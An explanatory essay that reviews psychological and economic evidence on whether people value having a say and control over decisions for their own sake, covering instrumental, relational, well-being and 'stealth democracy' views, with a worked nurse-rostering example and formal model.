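# Do People Value Voice and Control for Their Own Sake? The Evidence

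## What it means to value a procedure apart from its outcome

People affected by a decision often care how it was made and who made it, as well as what they got from it. Psychologists study this concern as procedural justice, which is how fairly an authority makes decisions and treats people, in the eyes of those affected. The psychologist John Thibaut and the legal scholar Laurens Walker began the experimental work in the 1970s with students' reactions to simulated disputes, and others have since extended it to courts, police stops, tax offices and workplaces. Some economists instead use the term procedural utility for the well-being people get from the way a decision comes about. Throughout this work, researchers dispute whether people want a say only because it tends to get them more of what they want, or whether they would still want one to some degree even if it changed nothing.

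Suppose two nurses on the same ward, Mara and Jonas, have to work the late shift next Saturday for the same pay, and dislike it equally. Before drawing up the roster, the ward manager asked Mara which shift would suit her and why, but didn't ask Jonas, who found his name on the noticeboard. If Jonas is more annoyed than Mara, the shift itself can hardly be the reason. In *Introducing Procedural Utility*, Frey, Benz and Stutzer (2003) give a similar example of faculty members who are unhappy that nobody consulted them on a decision they perfectly agree with.

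Mara had voice, the chance to state one's views to whoever decides, whether or not they influence the decision. She had it even if the manager ignored every word. The article *Feeling heard* doesn't require influence either, but it uses a stricter definition, under which people must feel that they can get their views taken into account. A manager who visibly isn't listening gives people voice only under the first definition.

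Process control goes further, giving people control over what information and arguments reach the decision-maker. Mara would have it if she could put her childcare times in front of the manager and answer a colleague who wanted the same slot. Decision control is the power to make the decision, which she would have if she filled in the roster. Both terms come from Thibaut and Walker. In *Voice, Control, and Belonging*, a review of the field, MacCoun (2005) shows how ordinary legal procedures divide the two kinds of control. People who bargain directly with each other keep both. In mediation they hand some process control to the mediator but can still refuse the deal. In an adversarial trial they present their own evidence but don't decide the verdict. They have neither kind of control before an inquisitor, who gathers the evidence and rules on it.

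Suppose Mara, a nurse, is more likely to get a shift she likes if she speaks up to her manager. Her voice then has instrumental value, which is the worth of voice or control as a means to better outcomes. Voice or control has intrinsic value if a person still values speaking up or deciding when the outcomes are equal. To isolate that value, a researcher has to equalize what people expect as well as what they get. Even if speaking up doesn't change Mara's current shift, it may lead her to expect that the manager will go easy on her at Christmas, and that expectation already makes her better off.

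Frey and colleagues accept that being asked can be called an outcome if "outcome" covers everything a person values. They keep the separate category because economists' models in practice count money and other instrumental results and leave out the consultation. They compare it with transaction costs, which were always costs but became useful to economists once they had a name. That seems a fair answer, but it gives "intrinsic" a weaker meaning than the word suggests. Mara may like being asked because it shows that the manager respects her, which in one sense makes her voice a means to respect. It still counts as intrinsic here because it is not a means to a better shift.

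### The value of choosing, in symbols

Freundt, Herz and Kopp (2026), in *Choosing (not) to choose*, separate the two kinds of value formally. In the simplest version of their model, the net value of making a choice oneself, compared with leaving it to someone else, is

$$B + d - p$$

Here $B$ is the outcome benefit of choosing, $d$ is whatever the person gains or loses from choosing as such, and $p$ is the price of keeping the choice. The person keeps the choice if the sum is above zero. The outcome benefit is the value of the option she would pick, minus the average value of what the other decider would pick, weighted by how likely she thinks each pick is:

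$$B = \max_x u(x) - \sum_x \pi(x)\,u(x)$$

where $u(x)$ is the value to her of option $x$ and $\pi(x)$ is her own estimate of the chance that the other person picks it.

Suppose the early shift is worth €60 to Mara and the late shift €40. She thinks that the manager, if left to decide, would give her the early shift with a probability of 70%, so leaving it to him is worth 0.7 × 60 + 0.3 × 40 = €54. Choosing for herself gets her the early shift, worth €60, so $B$ is 60 − 54 = €6. Nurses who attend a planning meeting may pick their own shift, and the meeting costs Mara €8 in lost time. If $d$ is €5, the sum is 6 + 5 − 8 = €3, and she goes. An economist who left out $d$ would get 6 − 8 = −€2 and predict that she stays at home.

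Nobody can infer $d$ from Mara's attendance. If she thought less of her manager, she might put her chance of getting the early shift from him at only 40%. Leaving the choice to him would then be worth €48, and $B$ would rise to €12. She would attend even if $d$ were −€3, since 12 − 3 − 8 = €1. So a nurse who attends may enjoy choosing or dislike it, and telling which requires knowing her belief about the manager, which rosters don't record. Freundt and colleagues conclude that, to the best of their knowledge, nobody can identify the intrinsic part from survey answers or observational data. Their solution is to make $B$ zero. If both shifts are worth €50 to Mara, she doesn't care which one the manager would pick, so the most she will pay to choose for herself is exactly $d$. The willingness-to-pay experiments use this idea or variants of it.

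A person's $d$ can be negative in practice, because choosing takes effort and can bring blame, or guilt towards the colleague who gets the worse shift. Someone with a $d$ of −€4 would pay up to €4 to have another person decide between two equally good options. In Freundt and colleagues' experiments, a sizeable minority of participants paid to give up the choice.

The term $d$ measures the difference between choosing and leaving the choice to someone else, so a positive $d$ may reflect pleasure in deciding or displeasure at another person's deciding. In *Decision Rights*, Neri and Rommeswinkel split it into a taste for freedom, a taste for power over others and a dislike of interference, and find that the dislike of interference best explains what their participants did. The size of $d$ may also depend on what a person chooses, rather than being a fixed amount added to the value of any outcome.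 For example, a late shift may feel less tiresome to Mara if she picked it herself.

The same calculation applies to voice, with "speaking" in place of "choosing". If talking to the manager would raise Mara's chance of getting the early shift from 70% to 80%, speaking has an outcome benefit of 10% of €20, or €2. If he has already printed the roster and she knows it, that benefit is zero, and any wish to speak to him anyway is part of $d$.

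### Four kinds of measurement

Most of the evidence in psychology consists of fairness ratings. After a hearing or an experiment, people answer questions such as how fairly someone treated them, on a scale from 1 to 8, for example. Researchers can collect these ratings as easily from real litigants as from students. When an experimenter gives voice to some participants at random and their ratings rise, voice caused the rise. But the ratings don't show how much participants value voice, because they give up nothing by rating a procedure highly. MacCoun lists this as a standard worry, along with two others: losers may want to look like good sports, and a question about fairness overlaps in meaning with a question about satisfaction. Consistent with the last worry, fairness ratings and general reactions to the session correlated at 0.78 in the second of two experiments in *Revisiting the Instrumentality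 of Voice* (Hildreth, Moore and Blader, 2014). A person can also call a procedure fair because she thinks it gets the facts right, in which case she is praising it for its outcomes.

Life-satisfaction reports come closer to measuring welfare. Surveys usually ask people how satisfied they are with their life as a whole, from 0 ("not at all") to 10 ("completely"), and researchers compare the answers of people who have more control with those of people who have less. This can pick up benefits that nobody would think of paying for, but other things also affect the answers. The OECD (2025), whose guidelines many statistical offices follow, notes that people give higher scores over the telephone than face to face. It also advises against asking the question straight after questions on income or political beliefs, which complicates research on happiness and democracy. It lists several problems in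 analysing the answers, including reverse causality (contented people may seek out more control) and shared method variance, where a good mood raises a respondent's ratings of both her job and her life. Another is adaptation. Because people get used to changes, an unchanged score after a loss of control does not prove that the control was worthless to them. The main problem is that researchers can rarely equalize the outcomes. Frey and colleagues, who use the higher job satisfaction of the self-employed as evidence for procedural utility, admit that they cannot hold outcomes perfectly constant, since many features of a job never appear in the data.

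Willingness to pay measures the strength of the preference. Participants give up real money to keep a decision or to get rid of it, and because the experimenter can choose options that make $B$ close to zero, this measure isolates $d$ better than any other. However, the stakes are usually small, and the choices are often between lotteries, which are very different from a ward roster. The payment also reflects the value of one more choice to someone who may have been making choices all day. Freundt and colleagues add that a person may pay to keep a choice when someone offers to take it away, yet be no worse off if another person had simply decided without any such offer. They also compared participants' payments with five established survey measures of autonomy and control and found no relation with any of them. This may reflect a limitation of the surveys, most of which measure how much control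 people think they have rather than how much they want. It may equally mean that payments over lotteries don't capture everything people mean by running their own lives.

Evidence also comes from behaviour outside the laboratory, such as whether litigants accept an award, taxpayers comply, or citizens vote. The stakes are real, and the evidence doesn't depend on what people tell an interviewer out of politeness. In the 1980s New Jersey began sending smaller car-accident suits to short arbitration hearings, and by MacCoun's account the share settled privately fell from 92% to 45%. Many litigants evidently preferred a hearing to a settlement, but their choice doesn't reveal their motive. A litigant may want to tell his story, or he may expect the arbitrator to award him more than the other side would offer. Taxpayers likewise comply out of both respect for the tax office and fear of it. The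 New Jersey litigants did rate telling their side above winning, which supports the first motive, but those ratings have the same weaknesses as the fairness questionnaire.

### What else could explain a preference for having a say

The simplest alternative explanation is that the procedure improves the outcome. A manager who asks about childcare draws up a better roster, and voters with more power may get better schools. Even a person who places no value on the procedure itself ($d = 0$) would then report higher satisfaction. To rule this out, researchers must either make the options equally good or let people speak only when the decision can no longer change.

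Even then, people may wrongly believe that they have influence. Hildreth and colleagues ran a creativity contest that half of the entrants would win regardless of what anyone said. Entrants who could argue for their own work rated their chances higher than those who could not. Their higher expectations did little to explain why they also found the contest fairer, so the mistaken belief need not account for the whole appeal of voice. But $B$ depends on what people believe, and a researcher who knows that voice had no effect still has to show that participants knew it too. Researchers can check this by asking participants what they expect before they learn the result.

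Distrust of whoever would decide instead is harder to separate from valuing control for its own sake, because the two look alike. If Mara wants to choose because she thinks the manager careless or spiteful, her reason is wholly about her shifts and belongs in $B$. But if she trusts him to choose exactly as she would and still objects to his choosing, the objection belongs in $d$. Bartling, Fehr and Herz (2013), in *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, add that someone who hands over a decision often takes on a gamble with unknown odds, so a dislike of risk or uncertainty can look like a desire for control. Freundt and colleagues found that people pay about half as much to keep a choice when a coin would decide for them instead of another person. Since the options were equally good by design, that looks like a dislike of being subject to someone else's choice rather than a fear of bad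 results. Surveys cannot separate these motives as precisely. In *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026), a survey of 289 people in the United States about handing tasks to AI agents, those who trusted the AI more were more willing to let it take over. That finding alone doesn't show whether the others wanted control or only doubted the results.

Finally, something about the people themselves may lead them both to have more control and to be more content. Independent-minded people may be more likely to start businesses and also more cheerful by temperament, so the self-employed could be happier than employees even if self-employment had no effect. Culture can mislead in the same way. *A Cross-Country Study of Preferences for Choice Autonomy* (2025) found that the general population of nine countries preferred to make their own choices, but the preference differed starkly between countries,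 and within countries it was stronger among people who prize self-reliance and personal identity. Following the same person over time helps with this problem, and random assignment helps more because it spreads temperaments and upbringings evenly across the groups. However, people who are randomly given a voice may still want it because it has real influence, because they imagine it does, out of distrust, or for all these reasons at once.

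## Four views of why people want a say

MacCoun describes a settlement conference in an American civil case. The lawyers had agreed on terms, but the plaintiff's lawyer warned that the client might refuse them because she wanted a judge to hear her. So the judge put on his robe as if for a trial and let her testify in an otherwise empty courtroom. Afterward, she accepted the settlement.

Nothing in MacCoun's account suggests that the terms changed, so telling the story seems to have mattered in itself. There are at least four possible reasons, each with a theory behind it. She may have believed that a judge who heard her would make sure she got enough. Having a judge take the time to listen may have shown her that the court took her seriously. She may have valued taking part in settling her own case, whatever the court thought of her. Or perhaps she had never wanted control, and only needed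 to see that someone with no stake in the deal had looked at it.

### Voice as a means

Thibaut and Walker assumed that people in a dispute want a good result. If they can't agree, someone else has to decide, and they lose decision control. They can still protect themselves by keeping process control, because choosing the evidence gives them some influence on the verdict. On this account, people call such a procedure fair because it gives them the best remaining chance of the result they want.

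Thibaut and Walker's early experiments tested when people are willing to let a third party decide. In *Procedural Justice*, a 1977 review of Thibaut and Walker's book of the same name, Diamond and Zeisel report that participants wanted more third-party control when time was short, when a standard existed for resolving the matter, and when they were competing with each other. Diamond and Zeisel also point out that the experimenters banned compromise, which is how most real lawsuits end.

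Thibaut and Walker turned their theory into advice for courts in a 1978 article, *A Theory of Procedure*, which Sevier (2020), in *A [Relational] Theory of Procedure*, reconstructs step by step. They divide disputes by what the parties stand to gain. In a cognitive conflict, such as a disagreement between scientists about a fact, everyone benefits from the right answer. In a conflict of interest, any result that gives one side more gives the other less, so the two sides will never agree that one answer is correct, and they judge the decision by how fairly it divides things. Thibaut and Walker put all lawsuits in this group, even a trial over who committed a crime, because the state and the defendant want incompatible results.

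Thibaut and Walker recommend an inquisitor for a cognitive conflict, because one neutral person in charge of the search can follow a single plan, which makes relevant evidence easier to find and track. They recommend an adversarial hearing for a conflict of interest, because the parties know their own circumstances best and can present them to the judge in full. The parties will also slant the evidence, but Thibaut and Walker accept this to get a hearing that both sides regard as fair.

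The slanting showed up in an experiment they ran with the psychologist Allan Lind. Participants acting as advocates told the court almost none of the facts that hurt their client, while neutral investigators reported favourable and unfavourable facts about equally. But the adversarial hearing did better at limiting the influence of earlier cases. Some participants first read a series of cases in which most of the actions were unlawful, then heard fifty facts about a new case, half of them on each side. The earlier cases swayed them less when two opponents presented twenty-five facts each than when one person presented all fifty.

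When Thibaut and Walker asked people which hearing they preferred, most chose the adversarial one. Students who played the accused in a business-espionage case favoured it, and so did observers and people who didn't yet know which side of the dispute they would be on. Students in France and Germany also preferred it, although their own courts are closer to the inquisitorial model. The experiment that best fits the theory tested three features of the adversarial hearing separately. Adding a second lawyer, putting the lawyer on the client's side and letting the client choose the lawyer each raised participants' satisfaction by the same amount, while observers responded only to the second lawyer. That makes sense if control over one's lawyer matters mainly to someone with a case to win. On the other hand, Thibaut and Walker expected an active judge to make participants feel they had less control,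 yet the judge's behaviour had no effect on how just they found the hearing.

Diamond and Zeisel mainly object that the inquisitorial hearing in these experiments was at times a parody of a real one. Its judge learned about the case only by questioning the parties, and stopped when he thought he had enough. In European courts, the lawyers propose most of the evidence and can ask their own questions after the judge has finished. The students may therefore have been rejecting a procedure that left them almost no control. If so, we learn little about whether they would want more control than a real French litigant has. Sevier also cites a later study in which Americans preferred the adversarial system and Dutch participants preferred the inquisitorial one, and each group thought its own choice was fairer.

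Sevier's own three experiments undermine another part of the theory, Thibaut and Walker's account of how the public sees lawsuits. His participants saw a "whodunit" murder case as mainly a search for the truth. They were also more willing to accept a court's decision when the procedure suited the dispute, for example when an inquisitorial hearing settled a question of fact. But people who want a fact-finder for factual disputes are still judging the procedure by what it delivers, which is the core of the instrumental view.

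In 1980 the psychologist Gerald Leventhal proposed six rules by which people judge any decision about who gets what. *Organizational Justice* lists five of them: consistency, bias suppression, accuracy, correctability and ethicality. The sixth, representativeness, means that the process should reflect the concerns of everyone it affects. On the ward where Mara and Jonas work, a manager who followed these rules would treat every month's requests alike, keep no good shifts for his friends, get Mara's childcare times right and change the roster if he had made a mistake. Voice helps with much of this, since a manager who never asks won't learn the childcare times, but it is harder to argue that ethicality leads to better shifts.

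Standard economics also treats decision rights as a means to an end. In Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole's 1997 model of authority in firms, a boss who keeps the right to decide can block projects that suit only her subordinate. But a subordinate who expects to be overruled works less hard at finding good projects. Because the boss in the model doesn't value authority for its own sake, she should keep it only if the bad projects would hurt her more than the lost effort.

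A right to decide can even have negative value. Suppose one of Saturday's two shifts will be calm and the other hectic, and Mara can't tell which. The calm shift is worth €60 to her and the hectic one €40, so choosing blind gives her €50 on average. If the manager has seen the admissions list and would give her the calm shift 80% of the time, letting him choose is worth 0.8 × 60 + 0.2 × 40 = €56. On the standard account, she would pay up to €6 to have him decide.

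People also like having a say in contests where it can't help them all. Hildreth and colleagues explain this with an experiment by other researchers, in which students gave themselves a 70% chance of beating a fellow student in a quiz on television sitcoms but a 6% chance in one on the native plants of the Amazon. They forgot that an easy quiz is easy for the opponent too. Similarly, contestants who have a say may think about what they can say and forget that their rivals can speak too. That would explain why the entrants who could speak in Hildreth and colleagues' creativity contest had high hopes of winning. Yet in the first of the two experiments, entrants' expectations had almost no relation to how fair they found the contest (a correlation of 0.035), which counts against the idea that people call voice fair because they expect it to help them win.

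If the instrumental view is right, people should want a say more when it has more influence. They should stop wanting one once they are sure that speaking will affect neither this decision nor any later one.

### Voice as a sign of standing

By the late 1980s Lind and another psychologist, Tom Tyler, had come to think that this account missed much of what people get from a hearing. In their 1988 group-value model, people need groups for things they can't get alone, but they have to let others make decisions, and those others may neglect or exclude them. Because people can't foresee every decision, they look for signs of where they stand, such as how an authority treats them. A manager who asks Mara's opinion shows that it counts on the ward, but if he posts the roster without a word, he suggests to Jonas that his doesn't. Tyler and Sevier (2014) write in *How Do the Courts Create Popular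 Legitimacy?* that fair procedures "carry messages of status and inclusion".

Tyler and Lind's relational model of 1992 extends the idea from particular procedures to authorities in general. Lind, Tyler and Huo (1997), in *Procedural Context and Culture*, list the three signs that people look for: neutrality, or having no favourites; trust in the authority's benevolence, meaning that it is trying to do right by them even when it rules against them; and recognition of their status, which comes mostly through politeness and respect. MacCoun regards recognition of status as the model's most distinctive addition, since Leventhal's list already covered the other two. Tyler, in *Mechanisms of Legal Effect*, instead groups voice and neutrality under fair decision making, and trust and respect under fair treatment. Voice is then only one of four things people look for, and an authority that refuses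 it might make up for part of the loss by being courteous.

Disrespect is often hard to separate from a bad result. In a case MacCoun mentions, members of the Los Angeles City Council visibly ignored a presentation by a strip-club owner's lawyer and then ruled against the owner. An appeal court later held that citizens have a right to courteous treatment. The owner may have resented the insult, but he may equally have resented losing a case he could have won if the councillors had listened.

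The relational model predicts that fair treatment matters most when it comes from one's own group. If voice is a means to an end, one would expect the reverse, if anything, because people most need to make their case before a hostile outsider. The studies MacCoun reviews mostly favour the relational model here. In American workplaces, and among Japanese and Western teachers of English in Japan, people cared more about how the other person treated them when the conflict was with a member of their own group, and more about what they got when it was with an outsider. Procedure also had a stronger effect on people who scored high on a scale of the need to belong.

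Lind and Kees van den Bos later added that people rely on procedure when they don't know whether they can trust the person deciding. In their experiments, voice had less effect on participants who already knew. If that holds on the ward, the manager's question should matter less to Mara after ten years of working for him than in her first week.

But people may also want a trustworthy authority for material reasons. *The Role of Resource and Relational Concerns for Procedural Justice* includes a study in which Salvadorans assessed their government and a procedure for seeking redress after a rights violation. Trust, neutrality and standing affected their judgments of fairness partly through relational concerns and partly through concern for resources. That seems right, since a judge who means well is also more likely to award people what they deserve.

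MacCoun reports that Tyler, Huo and Lind found in 1999 that people who compared procedures in advance wanted the best result, but afterwards judged a procedure by how they had been treated. Tyler and his colleagues trust the later judgment because they think people exaggerate their self-interest beforehand. MacCoun suspects that some of the people judging afterwards were reconciling themselves to a result they could no longer change.

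The political scientist Robert Lane applied the idea to government. In *Procedural Goods in a Democracy* (1988), he argued that governments supply procedural goods as well as material ones, and that dignity is one of them. On this view, a claimant who receives her full benefit after an hour of humiliating questions has still lost something, and an economist who counts only the payments will miss it. Dignity doesn't require her to control anything. Frey and Stutzer (2004), in *Beyond Outcomes*, cite Lane for the point that a procedure can make people worse off by straining their minds or forcing them to decide.

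### Control as a source of well-being

Frey and colleagues treat self-direction as good for people in its own right. They argue that procedures affect how people see themselves by meeting or frustrating three innate needs. Autonomy is the experience of organizing one's own actions, competence is the sense that one can manage one's surroundings, and relatedness is the feeling of being connected to others and respected as a member of a group. Because respectful treatment serves relatedness, their account of procedural utility includes most of the relational model. They add that a person benefits from deciding for herself, even if someone else would have made the same decision and treated her respectfully.

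The three needs come from self-determination theory, developed by the psychologists Edward Deci and Richard Ryan. Calling autonomy a need is a stronger claim than saying that people like it. If it is a need, people in every culture should do worse without it, even if they never ask for it, just as a vitamin deficiency harms people who have never heard of vitamins.

Deci and Ryan's autonomy differs somewhat from what economists mean by control, though. In their sense, a patient acts autonomously if she follows her doctor's advice because she understands and agrees with it, but not if she follows it to avoid a scolding. People can therefore have autonomy without the power to decide, so evidence that they need autonomy doesn't by itself show that they need decision control. Frey and colleagues give this distinction little attention when they infer that working under a boss is likely to reduce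 well-being.

Frey and Stutzer trace procedural utility to three sources. People value some institutions for how they reach decisions, such as the market for its freedom or democracy for its equality. They enjoy some activities for their own sake, and economists often cite gambling as an example. They also react to how other people treat them and to the motives behind it, so an injury hurts more if they think it was intentional. In *The Relevance of Procedural Utility for Economics*, however, Benz (2005) separates procedural utility from economists' work on intentions, so the boundaries of the concept are not settled.

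Institutions matter most for voice and control. A person may value a right that she never uses. Frey and Stutzer suggest that the right to vote could add more to her sense of self-determination than voting does, because she has the right all year round. In Thibaut and Walker's theory, an unused right is valuable only because its owner might one day need it.

The theory is easiest to tell apart from the others when someone accepts a loss to keep a decision. If Mara insists on picking one of the two unknown shifts herself, although the manager would probably choose better for her, she gives up an expected €6. Frey and Stutzer argue that standard theory cannot describe such a person consistently. Mara prefers calm shifts to hectic ones, yet she turns down the better chance of a calm one. Her choice is consistent with her preferences only if she also cares who chooses.

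Bernheim, Kim and Taubinsky (2024) argue in *Welfare and the Act of Choosing* that choosing can itself bring guilt, pride or anxiety, a related problem for economists who infer welfare from choices. If Mara feels guilty towards Jonas whichever shift she takes, her choice may show which shift she prefers, but not whether having to choose made her better off.

A theory that can attribute any odd choice to a taste for the procedure risks explaining nothing. Frey and Stutzer acknowledge this charge of tautology and reply that they measure well-being directly and specify in advance when it should be higher. Frey and colleagues predict, for instance, that people care more about procedures when they can't easily go elsewhere. They cite a survey in which 82% of respondents thought it unfair for a shop to raise the price of snow shovels the morning after a snowstorm, while only 63% objected in a similar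 case where customers had clear alternatives. This fits the prediction, but it also fits the instrumental view, because customers without alternatives have more money to lose.

Another survey that Frey and colleagues cite, of 900 people, bears more directly on control. Asked about ways to choose a site for an unwanted facility, 79% found negotiation acceptable, 39% a referendum and 32% a lottery. Negotiation leaves the most control with the people affected, so its lead fits Frey and colleagues' view. The other two figures fit it less well, because people found a lottery, which gives nobody any say, almost as acceptable as a referendum, which gives every citizen a vote.

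### The case that people want little control

Thibaut and Walker, Lind and Tyler, and Frey and colleagues all assume that people want a say. The political scientists John Hibbing and Elizabeth Theiss-Morse argue in *Stealth Democracy* (2002) that most Americans don't want much of a say in politics.

*Stealth Democracy* begins with the claim that most people care little about policy. Many citizens have no firm view on most issues and assume that the country broadly agrees about its goals, so that a competent person could simply carry them out. To people who believe this, argument in Congress looks like politicians and lobbyists squabbling over the spoils rather than settling real differences. They want a decision-maker who gains nothing personally from the decision, and they might well accept an unelected expert or a successful businessman. The title compares this ideal to a stealth aircraft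 because democratic accountability should exist but stay out of sight until someone needs it.

Many of the same people call for referendums and more power for ordinary citizens. Hibbing and Theiss-Morse attribute this to distrust. In their view, people ask for power to keep it from self-serving politicians, and would gladly hand it to anyone they believed to be selfless. Nurses may feel the same about rosters. Few want to spend their evenings drawing one up and then explain to a friend why she has to work at Christmas. They will demand a committee if they discover that the manager keeps the best shifts for himself, but they would prefer an honest manager. Lind and Tyler also stress the decision-maker's motives, but they expect people to welcome an invitation to speak, whereas Hibbing and Theiss-Morse expect many to find it a chore.

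A more sceptical argument is that people who say they want control are following a habit or making a mistake. People usually do better in daily life by choosing for themselves, because others know their tastes less well. The habit could carry over to situations where choosing has no benefit. Familiarity could also shape what people say they want, as the Dutch preference for inquisitorial courts suggests. Thibaut and Walker tried to guard against this by describing hearings without words such as "lawyer" or "judge". The overconfidence that Hildreth and colleagues found is a simpler mistake, since half of the contestants had to lose.

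Other scholars think people make the mistake of wanting too little. Tyler and McGraw argued in 1986 that "cultural socialization" leads citizens to focus on their chances to speak rather than their real control over decisions. Cohen, a critic of worker participation, warned that employers can offer a limited say as a cheap way to win loyalty. MacCoun recalls an insurance executive who wanted to make meetings between clients and claims adjusters more formal so that fewer clients would contest their claims.

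On this reading, the judge's robe was a trick that worked on the plaintiff. MacCoun proposes checking whether people understand how the decision was made. If the plaintiff knew that the judge would not change the terms and still felt better for having spoken, it is hard to say that anyone fooled her.

### Where the four views part

All of these theories can explain why people rate a hearing as fairer when they have had a chance to speak. They disagree about cases where speaking can't change anything. On Thibaut and Walker's theory, such voice has no value if people know it is useless. Lind and Tyler expect it to keep much of its value if the authority listens sincerely, and to become an insult if the authority doesn't. Procedural utility gives a less definite prediction, because people may enjoy expressing themselves, but talking to someone who has already decided does little for their autonomy.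 Hibbing and Theiss-Morse would expect people to want such voice only as reassurance about the decider's motives. Lind, Kanfer and Earley tested this case in a 1990 goal-setting experiment in which some participants could speak only after the decision. Such tests are difficult because, as Hildreth and colleagues note, people who speak after a decision often think that what they say may still make some difference.

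Payments for control mainly test procedural utility. In standard economics, people pay only for a better outcome. Under the relational model, they have little reason to pay to choose between two equally good lotteries, because no authority is judging their worth, so paying for that choice would suggest that they care about control itself. If Hibbing and Theiss-Morse are right about more than politics, many people should pay to hand a decision over, at least to someone with nothing to gain from it. But these payments concern decision control, and someone who would pay nothing to decide may still be furious that nobody asked for her opinion.

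Laboratory stakes are small, so a defender of the instrumental view can reply that people with a lot to lose will care about the result. One answer comes from American federal courts, where litigants with up to $800,000 in dispute could accept an arbitrator's award or go to trial. MacCoun reports that acceptance was more strongly associated with how fair they found the procedure (a standardized coefficient of 0.47) than with the size of the award (0.20). But a litigant who thought the hearing fair may also have expected a trial to end the same way. Tyler's study of Chicago residents extends the argument to obedience to the law. Supporting the procedural utility view requires evidence that people with more control are more satisfied with their lives, not only with the hearing. Hibbing and Theiss-Morse would expect most people to stay away from public meetings they are free to attend.

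The theories also differ on what happens to people's wish for control after they lose it. If control is only a means, people should lose interest when it no longer gets them what they want. If voice is about standing, they should keep wanting it as long as they care about the group. If the wish is a habit, it should weaken with disuse, and if it comes from distrust, as in *Stealth Democracy*, it should fade when honest people take over. If Deci and Ryan are right, people may stop asking for control and still suffer from the lack of it, so a survey in which few complain would be weak evidence without information on how well those people are doing.

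## Whether voice matters when it cannot change the decision

In a 1990 experiment, Lind, Kanfer and Earley set a work goal for each of 179 male students. Some students had no say in the goal, some could give their views before the experimenter settled it, and the rest could give their views only afterwards, when it was too late to change the goal. The students then rated the fairness of the procedure on a five-point scale. The average rating was 2.43 among those with no voice, 3.15 among those who spoke afterwards and 3.70 among those who spoke beforehand.

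Students who spoke too late to change the decision rated the procedure 0.72 points higher than students who never spoke, although both groups had the same goal of 12. If people want a say only because it gets them a better result, the two groups should have been equally dissatisfied. The difference is more than half of the 1.27-point gap between students who never spoke and those who spoke in time.

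The top score is harder to interpret. When students spoke before the decision, the experimenter lowered their goal from 12 to 10, so they also got an easier task. Their extra 0.55 points could reflect satisfaction at having had some influence, or just relief at having less to do. To separate the two explanations, the experiment needed a group who spoke before the decision but still got a goal of 12.

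The students who spoke after the goal was fixed also thought they had more control than those with no voice (2.52 against 1.68). Once the researchers adjusted for perceived control, voice explained only 3% of the variation in fairness ratings, down from 19%.

Followers of Thibaut and Walker can cite that drop as support, because most of voice's effect on perceived fairness was associated with a feeling of control, as their theory predicts. If the students hoped that the experimenter would still relent, they valued voice because they thought it might change the decision, even though it couldn't.

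Relational theorists can reply that students with so little real control may have felt they had some because they were treated courteously. A student who thinks the experimenter takes him seriously may give higher answers to every question, including the one about control. Adjusting for perceived control would then also remove some of the effect of respect. The original 19% also partly reflects the students who spoke in time and had real influence, so it's no surprise that control accounts for much of it. The remaining 3% doesn't prove the relational case either, because a questionnaire can't measure all of a person's hopes of influence, and whatever it misses will look like an effect of voice without control. The experiment therefore shows that voice can make a procedure seem fairer without improving the result, but not that it would do so for people who were certain it was useless.

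### The chance to speak

People may not even need to use their voice for it to matter. In an experiment with 100 undergraduates, *Action or opportunity* (Avery, 2000) found that having the opportunity to speak predicted how fair they thought the procedure was, but actually speaking did not. Students were more likely to speak if they thought it would do some good. So people may stay quiet when speaking looks pointless and still think better of someone who would have let them speak. This is hard to explain if voice matters because people enjoy expressing themselves, since the students who stayed quiet expressed nothing. It fits the relational model, in which the invitation itself conveys respect. The instrumental view could also explain it, because people can value a chance to influence a decision without using it, as they value insurance they never claim on.

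*Group belongingness and procedural justice* (Van Prooijen, Van den Bos and Wilke, 2004) favours the relational model more clearly. In two experiments, voice made more difference to people whose peers had included them in a group than to people whose peers had left them out, although the procedure was unrelated to the inclusion. People who have just joined a group would plausibly look for signs of how it regards them, whereas it is hard to see why being left out should make voice less useful for getting a good result elsewhere.

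Employees often learn the size of their pay rise first and argue about it later. In *Effects of Procedural and Distributive Justice on Reactions to Pay Raise Decisions*, Folger and Konovsky (1989) surveyed 217 employees of an American manufacturing plant about their latest rise. They asked how much opportunity the employees had after the decision to tell their supervisor how they felt about it, find out the reasons or appeal. Employees who reported more opportunity trusted their supervisor more, even after Folger and Konovsky allowed for the size of the rise and how fair the employees thought it was. But they were not detectably happier with the rise itself.

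Lind and Tyler would predict roughly this result, because the hearing affected what people thought of the boss but not the money. However, appeals sometimes succeed, so this voice wasn't necessarily useless. Employees who already trust their supervisor may also be more likely to believe they could have complained.

### When asking makes things worse

Asking people for their views can leave them angrier than not asking if the authority then ignores what they say. Folger called this the "frustration effect." Suppose Mara spends half an hour explaining her childcare problems and then gets the worst possible shifts. She may be angrier than Jonas, who got bad shifts without being asked, because she also lost half an hour and saw her manager ignore her.

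The late speakers in Lind, Kanfer and Earley's study showed no sign of this frustration. If they had been hoping for a lower goal, the unchanged goal should have disappointed them and lowered their ratings towards those of the silent group, or below. Their ratings went up instead, which counts somewhat against the instrumental reading, unless the students were still hoping for a lower goal when they filled in the questionnaire.

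How people react to having or not having a say also depends on what they expected. Van den Bos's experiments on expected and unexpected voice raise a problem for the whole literature, because people who get no say may be reacting to a broken expectation rather than to the lack of a say itself. In many experiments, researchers tell participants in the "no voice" group that people normally get to speak but that this group won't.

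Hildreth and colleagues checked for this in the second of their creativity contests, which had 355 participants. Some entrants could argue for their work, others learned that entrants usually can but that this time they couldn't, and the rest heard nothing about it. On an eight-point scale, the average fairness ratings were 6.58 with voice, 6.28 with no mention of it and 6.09 after a refusal. The last two did not differ significantly, but entrants felt clearly less valued by the experimenter after a refusal than after no mention (5.23 against 5.49). Feeling valued also helped to explain why voice seemed fairer than a refusal, but it didn't reliably explain why voice seemed fairer than no mention. So this experiment's best evidence for the relational model comes from people who had just lost something that others get, and it may reflect the insult of a refusal more than the pleasure of a hearing.

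Brockner and Wiesenfeld (1996), in *An Integrative Framework for Explaining Reactions to Decisions*, reviewed 45 independent samples and found that the fairness of a procedure usually mattered most to people who had done badly. This finding, which concerns fair procedures in general, is close to the opposite of what the frustration effect seems to imply, that a hearing does the most harm when the result is bad. In one experiment they reviewed, participants did clerical work for fair or unfair pay, which the experimenter set using a more acceptable or a less acceptable procedure. Participants stole the most money when both the pay and the procedure were unfair. The pattern also appeared among employees facing layoffs, pay freezes and a smoking ban, and in samples from Germany, Hong Kong and the Netherlands.

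Self-interest and group value can both explain why a fair procedure matters to someone who has just lost. She wants to know whether she will keep losing, and a fair procedure suggests that she will win some later decisions. She may also want to know whether the loss was a sign of disrespect. Brockner and Wiesenfeld include both among four possible explanations and leave the choice between them to further research.

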